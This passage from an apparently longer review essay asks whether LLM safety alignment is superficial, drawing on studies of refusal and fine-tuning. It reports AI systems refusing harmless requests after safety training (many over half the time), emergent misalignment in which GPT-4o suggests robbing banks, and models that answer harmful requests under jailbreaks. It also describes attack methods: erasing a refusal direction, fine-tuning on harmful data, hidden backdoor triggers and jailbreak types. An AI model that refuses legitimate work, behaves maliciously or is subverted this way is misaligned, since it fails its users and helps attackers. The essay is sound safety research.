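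Lyu and colleagues use the strict form to prove that training changes the model's predictions very little after position t_c. The theorem covers SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Although DPO shows the model harmful answers as examples to avoid, the later words of those answers also produce only a weak training signal, because the base model predicts them confidently.

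The theorem's assumptions are strong, however. It assumes that the next token is nearly certain after the first few positions, but when Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the token's probability rose sharply and then levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and that it supports a softer version of the assumption. That is fair, but with ε at 0.5 the proof's central bound is so loose that it holds for any model. The theorem also limits how far training can move the weights in total, so it explains why light safety training tends to be shallow but doesn't rule out a deeper effect from longer or more forceful training.

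Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens with position in any model that writes one token after another, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction and later ones influence fewer. If that were the main cause, fine-tuning on mathematics should be about as shallow as safety training. However, *Sparse but Critical* found that SFT on reasoning problems changed tokens throughout the answer, although most strongly near the start. Lyu and colleagues' account fits this result better, because the steps of a solution are harder to predict than the later words of a refusal.

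Bach and colleagues showed that later positions in an answer matter. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did, which kept the two models' predictions different throughout the answer. The rate of harmful answers after a compliant start fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and scores on most tests of ability changed by only a point or two. The penalised tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, with no obvious connection to safety.

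Stock refusals may also cause a different problem, in how a model decides when to refuse. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied safety training in reasoning models. Standardised refusals are such easy targets, they argue, that training can reach them through superficial features of the request without learning to judge what the user intends. They describe three phases in a run of reinforcement learning:

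- In the first 40 steps or so, the model came to associate refusal with the standard formatting around the requests in its training data. Rewards rose quickly.
- From about step 40 to step 100, it relied less on formatting and more on alarming words. Rewards were already close to the maximum, but the model refused more and more harmless requests.
- After about step 100, nearly every answer earned full reward and the training signal dried up.

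The training signal disappears when all the answers to a prompt get full marks, because the method scores each answer relative to the others. This happens even if the model got those marks just by reacting to alarming words.

Liu and colleagues' shortcuts concern the request, whereas Qi and colleagues' concern the position within the answer. A model could have either problem without the other; for example, it might judge requests well and still be unable to stop halfway through a harmful answer. But both problems arise when training rewards an easy behaviour that is nearly always right on the training data. The remedies are also similar, because both add the missing cases to the training data. Liu and colleagues add harmless requests that contain the same alarming words. Together with training that makes the model less dependent on formatting, this cut wrongful refusals by more than 58 percent.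 Their theoretical account of the phases is only heuristic and rests on a simplified model.

### Could a short opening be enough?

A model's decision to refuse in its first few words can still be a good one, depending on what the refusal is based on. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a drug may say so in the first sentence because they have already thought about it.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning by switching off the parts of a model that mattered most for telling true answers from false ones in reasoning tasks. The model's internal signals still separated safe answers from unsafe ones, which the paper takes as confirmation that safety training is largely superficial. This evidence is suggestive but rather weak, because telling safe answers from unsafe ones was much the easier task. A model might still do an easy task after damage that stops it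 from doing a hard one, even if both depend on the same abilities.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, argue that developers should use the strong influence of the first few words instead of trying to reduce it. If those words determine the rest of the answer, they are the best place for a safety decision. The researchers trained models to begin every reply by briefly assessing what the user wants and whether it could cause real harm, then to write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then to answer. In one version, the reward was based on whether the model made the right decision for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless, so training needed no human or AI judge.

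This training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the effect faded over the rest of the reply. By Qi and colleagues' standard, the effect is still concentrated early in the reply, but it now covers a written judgement instead of an apology.

The tests used conversations in which a harmful request was spread over several messages. The table gives the share of safe replies, averaged over five such test sets, and the share of harmless requests the models refused on the harder of two tests for excessive caution:

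| Model | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. That seems to understate it, since both models ended up refusing more than half of the harmless requests on this test, although those requests are designed to look dangerous. On the easier test, refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen. If the opening contained a good assessment of the user's intent, we would hope to see fewer wrongful refusals.

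Their own experiments also cast doubt on how much the assessment contributes. When they removed only the decision, safety fell on every test set, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Removing only the assessment reduced safety much less, though the model refused more harmless requests. Most of the protection comes from committing to an answer, and the assessment mainly helps the model commit in the right cases.

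The rest of the reply also still depends on the written decision. When Ma and colleagues overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, although training had made the reply itself somewhat more robust. The attacks were fixed scripts that didn't adapt to the new defence, yet Llama still gave unsafe replies in about 41 percent of the conversations written by human attackers. Concentrating safety in the first few words may be harmless when the decision is sound and nobody can interfere with it, but these results don't show that either condition holds.

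Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) aimed for an effect that lasts through the whole answer in *SAVeR²*. They used reinforcement learning on reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. An AI grader scored whether the reasoning identified the danger in a request, whether the reasoning and answer were both free of harmful content and agreed with each other, and whether the answer offered something useful. On safety data, the KL divergence from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer. It stayed low on general data, so the training mainly changed how the models handled safety data.

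A sustained divergence doesn't prove deeper judgement, because Sun and colleagues first trained the models on examples with a standard sequence of assessing, identifying, justifying, refusing and redirecting, and a longer formula would also raise the divergence over a longer stretch. A test that scores the reasoning separately from the answer gives better evidence. Before this training, DeepSeek's R1, the 671-billion-weight model, gave safe answers 94.6 percent of the time, but its reasoning passed only 38.0 percent of the time, so more than half of its responses were safe without the right reasons. Afterwards, the figures were 98.8 and 73.0 percent.

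The smallest model gained much less. Its reasoning score rose from 11 to 31 percent, while a 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 25 to 78 percent. How much a model gains from training to reason about safety seems to depend on how well it can already reason, which fits the view that fine-tuning mostly draws on existing abilities.

This training also made models too cautious at first. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests before the training and 47.7 percent after it. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests and rewarded the model for answering them, wrongful refusals fell to 22.3 percent, while safety fell only from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. So training that affects more than the first few words does not by itself make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The training data still has to include both harmful requests to refuse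 and harmless ones to answer.

### What refusal looks like inside the model

The measurements so far concern the words a model produces, but researchers have also looked at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The activations at each token form a long list, and a "direction" is a pattern across that list that can be strong or weak.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests but otherwise preserved their abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B said it couldn't give three benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

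Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. This fits the findings about opening words. Whether the model refuses seems to be determined just before it starts writing and to show in the first few tokens, and the rest of the answer follows because the model tends to continue as it began.

The result has limits, even for these models. With the direction erased, Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 61 to 80 percent of test requests when the prompt contained no general instructions, but to only 4 to 23 percent when it included Meta's standard safety instructions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of requests that models tend to refuse, including requests that are harmful, lack information or ask for something the model can't do. They found clearly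 different directions for these sets, a few of them almost unrelated. After they erased the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of several kinds of request that didn't involve harm.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Refusal has a varied internal structure, but a crude intervention can still strengthen all of it at once.

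Any yes-or-no decision has to come down to something like one number at some point, so finding a single direction for refusal doesn't prove that safety training is superficial. It shows that the last step is simple, but not how much processing comes before it. That earlier processing may be better than the refusals suggest. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the choice to refuse it. Some attacks stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In those cases, safety training has connected the model's representation of harm too weakly to its behaviour.

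Other researchers have looked for the individual parts of a model that produce safe behaviour. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) treat safety training as teaching a model an implicit choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, and they trace this choice mainly to 1.3 to 1.4 percent of the model's units. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a different method, which picked out about 5 percent of neurons. Copying the activity of these neurons from a tuned model into an untuned one made the untuned model safer. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a small part of the network strongly influences refusal.

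*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that safety is not a separate filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model. In the 2024 experiments, the neurons that mattered for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered for helpfulness. This overlap may help explain why training a model to refuse more harmful requests so often makes it refuse harmless ones too.

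## Why can a little further training undo it?

A model learns in pretraining to write harmful answers as well as helpful ones. If a little information is enough to bring out the helpful answers, a little may also be enough to bring out the harmful ones. On this argument, the best evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is also a reason to distrust superficially aligned models.

A small change isn't necessarily easy to reverse. Someone can delete a file with one command and then need months to rewrite it. Safety training could in principle destroy something that a model would need a lot of data to relearn, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

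### Harmful and harmless training

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. A few updates to the model's weights raised the share of test requests it answered harmfully from 1.5 percent to 87.9 percent.

Like safety training, the further training mostly changed the opening words of responses. The model had given compliant openings a very low probability, so the training signal was strongest on those words.

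The researchers also tried harmless training data. The table shows the share of harmful answers to harmful requests after each complete training run:

| Further training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

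Training on harmful data undid the alignment of both models, while harmless data seriously weakened only Llama's, and only on some tasks. The symmetry argument explains the first result fairly well, but it doesn't explain why learning to summarise conversations should make one model more harmful and leave another almost unchanged.

Harmful training can also be hard to detect. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained the models to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a hidden trigger. Llama then gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time without the trigger and 90.9 percent with it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen only a modest decline in safety.

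Qi and colleagues taught a Llama model to stop partway through a harmful answer, and this deeper safety training helped somewhat. The model lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training, though often less thoroughly.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

If further training does its damage mainly through the opening words, protecting those words should prevent most of it. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing how strongly each token in the training data pushes on the model. Their method in effect multiplies the usual push by

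2 / (1 + r^β),

where r is how many times likelier the token has become since fine-tuning began, and β sets how strict the constraint is. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the multiplier is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning from most of each answer, but its first five tokens stay close to their old probabilities.

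With this constraint, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time after training on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9 percent without it. For Gemma, the figure fell from 81.6 to 1.9 percent. The constraint also reduced the damage from training on conversation summaries, from 23.4 to 3.2 percent in Llama, while the quality of the summaries hardly changed. But it lowered Llama's accuracy in mathematics after training from 41.7 to 37.4 percent.

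This is strong evidence that fine-tuning undoes safety largely by changing how answers begin, but weaker evidence that the constraint is a lasting fix. Each model in the test wrote its own opening, which is the part the constraint protects, so the test doesn't show what a model would do if its answer began by complying. The constraint also works only if whoever runs the training applies it.

### A pull back towards pretraining

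The change happens in the opening words, but this doesn't explain why it takes so little data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the distribution it learned in pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its resting length.

Their theory treats training as a form of data compression. Suppose a model has learned from several datasets and then receives a small amount of new training. According to their theorem, the new training damages the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data suffers about 100,000 times as much damage as the fit to the pretraining data.

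The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, but alignment comes after pretraining. It also assumes a particular distribution of the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

In the first of two tests, they checked whether moving a model back is easier than moving it forward. They saved copies of a model at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Training error was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but many of the differences were tiny. On safety data, a typical pair of errors for Llama-2-7B was 0.273 backward and 0.281 forward. The lower error could also just mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

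The other test is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this pattern continues, scaling up pretraining will make alignment easier to undo, though the largest model in the comparison had only 7 billion weights.

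### Sensitive directions and curved paths

Elasticity doesn't explain what happens to the weights, and at that level it is puzzling that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. Suppose safety depends on 1,000 directions in a space of a billion weights. A random update would put only about a millionth of its squared length into those directions, so training on an unrelated task should almost never affect safety.

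Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training doesn't follow a straight line. It may start out avoiding the sensitive directions, but the slope that guides it changes along the way and can bend its path towards them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distance moved in these directions early in training grows with the square of training time t. The harm grows with the square of that distance, so it increases at least in proportion to

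λγ²t⁴,

where λ measures how sharply safety falls off in the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly the path bends towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this bound by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. Harmful data needs no such detour, because it can push in the sensitive directions from the start.

Springer and colleagues prove that safety degrades if it depends on a few sharply sensitive directions and the training task bends the path of training towards them. This is weaker than their claim that the fragility of alignment is an intrinsic property of this kind of training. Measurements on models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights suggest that a few directions matter much more than the rest. But the main experiments didn't measure the bending, which is the new part of the theory, and the researchers say that calculating it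 still takes too much computation.

They measured how far the final change in the weights pointed in sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score separated the datasets that made models harmful from those that didn't, with one exception. When they trained only LoRA's added weights, the score had no clear relationship to harm. Even the first result shows only that harm correlates with movement in sensitive directions, whatever caused the movement.

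Some of the researchers' results contradict their claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. After LoRA training on conversation summaries or mathematics, the 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 1.10 on a five-point harmfulness scale, compared with 1.11 before. Together with Gemma's results, these scores suggest that harmless training does not inevitably damage safety.

### Why narrow training is easier to reverse

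*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* looks at the model's predictions instead of its weights. It tracks S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and divides each change in S into two forces. A driving force comes from the new training data, and a rebound force comes from the model's current predictions. In the simplest case the rebound force is

−S Σp₊² + (1 − S) Σp₋²,

where p₊ and p₋ are the next-token probabilities in aligned and non-aligned answers. A sum of squares is 1 if one token is certain and 0.1 if ten are equally likely. The force against alignment is therefore strongest when a model is nearly always aligned and its aligned answers are all alike, as stock refusals are. When S is close to zero, the force points the other way, so misaligned models should be unstable too.

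Experiments on small models fit these predictions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safety data that ranged from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Developers can use this finding even if the theory is wrong, because varied refusals are easy to produce.

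The paper also reports that earlier training leaves traces that ordinary tests miss. The researchers trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores were back near the starting point, and then repeated the original training. Models that had trained longer the first time relearned faster. This helps when restoring a safe model that has lost its safety, but a misaligned model that appears to be fixed will also become misaligned again faster.

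The evidence for the forces is indirect, because nobody can yet measure them in a large model. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data. The experiments differ from Ji and colleagues' on one point. Reversed models returned to about the same baseline however long they had trained, while Ji and colleagues' models ended up worse after more safe training. The finding that alignment reverses quickly is better established than any of these explanations for it.

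### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Alignment can fail in ways other than the loss of refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals because the model misbehaves even when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

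OpenAI researchers found the same effect with many kinds of bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the car-maintenance version for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers about the same subjects didn't have this effect. A version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training became about as misaligned as the normal one, so the effect was not just a loss of safety training.

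Later experiments reproduced the effect in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four of them on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from zero to 40.7 percent in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, after training on risky financial data.

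The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the villains. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that became stronger after bad training and was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter and colleagues got similar results with other models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for such broad generalisation as unresolved, because researchers have tested competing explanations on different models and data.

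Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only changes style. Fine-tuning on data about cars changed the model's advice about money from legal to criminal. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could reply that the fine-tuning merely selected a different voice learned in pretraining. That may well be true, and it would preserve the claim that behaviour comes from pretraining. But if a model's "format" includes whether it recommends robbing banks, calling the choice of format superficial is misleading.

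### The way back

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, even though the misalignment had come from code.

Training on wrong answers in one subject made GPT-4o broadly malicious, and training on a small number of good answers in another made it behave again. Neither change seems likely in a model with stable values. Either its training had never given it settled values, or such values are much easier to change than "settled" suggests.

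Restoring a model's good behaviour may even be easier than disrupting it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built datasets that combined three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice or writing summaries. Misalignment spread widely between subjects but less well between tasks. But training on good data from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

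This result complicates the idea of elasticity, because GPT-4o returned to being a helpful assistant, which is not how a model behaves after pretraining alone. If models do tend to revert, they seem to revert to their state before the latest round of training, which for a deployed model already includes its alignment.

Even after further training, some of GPT-4o's bad behaviours remained above their original levels on a broader set of tests. The version that recovered through training on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject may mostly stop the misbehaviour from spreading, without removing the narrow habit that caused it.

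The speed of recovery can also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice misaligned the model again. They write in the abstract that rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but their results show the loss of protection more clearly. They studied one model and mainly one dataset, so their findings are more a reason to be careful about exact figures, such as 120 examples, than a reason to doubt the effect.

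### Where the symmetry fails

Pretraining data contains stories about villains, but training on more of them isn't enough to make a model behave like a villain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned directions and found many stories of domination and cruelty. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same material did. Whether training makes a model more or less aligned therefore depends on the form of the data as well as the amount of information in it.

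Removing harmful material before pretraining may not stop further training from undoing safety training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Beyond Safe Data*, using small models and an artificial body of medical knowledge. They removed every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm, but kept statements about drugs' side effects. The models could work out the missing statements by reversing the ones they had seen. After safety training and then harmless fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 43 percent of harmful requests.

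Removing all mention of bad outcomes nearly eliminated the problem, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from about 73 to 54 percent. The symmetry argument can therefore apply even when pretraining data contains no harmful answers, because useful knowledge can be enough. But safety isn't always equally easy to undo. When Li and colleagues added short safety judgements throughout the training text, the figure fell to 2 percent.

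The argument also fails if "good behaviour" means reliable alignment. A few examples can make a model either helpful or harmful on average, but this symmetry doesn't extend to reliability. An attacker only needs the model to be harmful on average, while a developer who wants safety needs it to behave well reliably.

### Who is exposed

People who only send messages to a chatbot can't undo its safety training this way, because they can't change its weights. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it without a constraint on the first five tokens or a check on the data. Ji and colleagues warn that better methods of reversing alignment would make such models much easier to misuse. Safety training still protects ordinary users of an open-weight model, but it does little to stop someone willing to retrain it.

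Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers are in a better position, because they keep the weights and can inspect the data, restrict the training and test the result. But a filter for harmful content may miss incorrect data that looks innocent, such as bad advice about car maintenance, and Wang and colleagues warn that somebody could use such data to misalign a model deliberately. A customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, as training on conversation summaries did with Llama. Developers face the same risk in their own training, and Wang and colleagues advise them to be especially careful to check that the data used near the end of it is correct.

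Access to a model's activations may give companies some warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the direction associated with dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment.

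## What do jailbreaks of deployed models show?

People who can't retrain a model can still look for a jailbreak, an input that gets past its safety training. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. This matters because serious misuse usually takes many questions and answers.

Jailbreaks show that harmful abilities survive safety training and that models don't reliably refuse harmful requests. They don't prove that alignment only taught models a style, because several other explanations fit them just as well. Much of the recent progress against jailbreaks comes from safeguards outside the model.

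### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later model required a new kind of attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

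The effort needed for a jailbreak can vary almost as much within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Xander Davies said that the institute's team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The time also varies between developers, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it presumably depends on the attackers' skill and on what they try first.

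In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that more capable models tended to be only a little harder to jailbreak, although they should understand better what a user is up to. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). The difference was far smaller than 40-fold. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in defences.

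### What it costs to break four products

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tries to measure robustness in dollars. The researchers tested four leading models in June and July 2026 with 1,500 combinations of known attack techniques, 1,000 generated at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called an attack universal if it got harmful answers to at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

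| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound, since nobody in the study broke either model. An attacker using this method would probably have to spend more than that to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

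None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but this shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is no higher than 0.3 percent. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so something like 300,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The automated graders also missed about 24 percent of the jailbreaks that humans judged successful. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score about 76 percent, just above the threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

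Biology differed from the other four areas, as it had in the institute's tests. Among the attacks that experts chose, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable.

### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, because they would cost too much to run at this scale. These methods can succeed where fixed attacks fail. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

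Different attackers have also gotten different results on the same models. FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, did not include a universal jailbreak. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

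The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none afterwards. The institute expected further testing to find similar attacks. A zero in FAR.AI's table is therefore good evidence that a model resists common attacks, but not that it would withstand a day of attacks by a skilled team.

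OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which seems harder to jailbreak. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked them. But OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make them hard to find.

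### Does a jailbreak prove that alignment is superficial?

The argument from jailbreaks is that the alignment of well-trained models is superficial. People can get these models to give harmful answers, so training must have left the harmful abilities in place. According to this argument, a model that still has these abilities and sometimes uses them has only learned to sound well behaved.

The premise about abilities is well supported. The institute's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so safety training hadn't destroyed the knowledge. This fits the claim that abilities come from pretraining, but it is weak evidence about how deep alignment goes, since a pharmacist can know which doses are lethal and still be deeply committed to not harming anyone.

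Jailbreaks also show that a model that tends to decline dangerous requests may still answer some of them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a system declined a dangerous request at first but gave detailed instructions after thousands of automated prompts. A single universal jailbreak shows that a model isn't reliably aligned, whether its developers trained it on a thousand examples or a great deal of human feedback.

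Gaps in what a model learned don't show that it learned only style. That inference assumes that any training that taught more than style would have closed every gap. But a model could have learned fairly well which requests are harmful and still fail where its understanding is incomplete, so we should expect jailbreaks either way. Suppose jailbreaks are certain to exist if training taught only style, and 95 percent likely if it taught something deeper but imperfect. Finding one would then multiply the odds of the style explanation by 1/0.95, an increase of about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the factor will be close to 1 whenever jailbreaks are very likely under both explanations.

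If a model declines harmless requests that look like known attacks and accepts harmful ones that don't, it has probably learned to react to how requests look. It has probably learned something more general if it resists new kinds of attack after training on old ones.

### Other reasons models give in

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the best-known alternative explanations. They argue that safety training fails in two ways, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

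Objectives compete because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. A prompt can make it hard to do all three at once. Wei and colleagues think this conflict is partly built into RLHF. In the version used for InstructGPT, training maximises roughly

reward − β × (KL divergence from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ set how much the last two terms matter. These terms help to preserve the model's abilities, but they also mean that training trades safety off against staying close to what the model did before. Making the model larger doesn't remove the trade-off.

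Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request written in a form that the safety examples never included, and answer it as if it had no safety training.

Wei and colleagues based attacks on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3 percent of the requests without an attack, and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model.

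They then altered two attacks to remove most of the conflict between objectives. Success against GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 percent for one attack and from 25 percent to zero for the other, which is good evidence that the conflict mattered. They also found evidence of mismatched generalisation. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to some disguised requests, which it understood and answered but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand.

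*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports more recent support for the mismatch from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis but says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail.

Competing objectives are compatible with deeper alignment, because a model may have learned to avoid harm in a meaningful sense and still sometimes give more weight to following instructions. Mismatched generalisation fits the superficial view better, because training that doesn't carry over to new forms of a request may have taught the model only to react to the old ones. Claude v1.3, for example, had apparently learned to refuse role play whether or not the request was harmful. It refused every role-play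 attack, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and other attacks still worked.

Jailbreaks may also reflect a general weakness of neural networks. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, and a model that decides which requests to decline is also a kind of classifier. An attacker can search for its mistakes even if it judges nearly all ordinary requests correctly. The analogy is imperfect because jailbreaks draw out an ability instead of causing an error, as Wei and colleagues point out. But the error may be the decision to help, after which the model uses its abilities as normal.

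Sometimes the model may be deceived about what the user wants, just as a locksmith who cares about not helping burglars may be tricked into opening a door for one. Timm and colleagues checked how models judged the undisguised requests about chemistry and explosives, where experts had disagreed about how harmful some requests were. Every model considered nearly all of them harmful and refused them. This doesn't show whether the models recognised the harm once an attack had disguised the request. Deception can't explain every case, though, because models sometimes comply while still representing a request as harmful.

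Shallow safety alignment is also a cause of jailbreaks, but probably not the only one. When Qi and colleagues trained a model to deepen its alignment, the success rate of an attack through the prompt fell by only about half.

### The model and the safeguards around it

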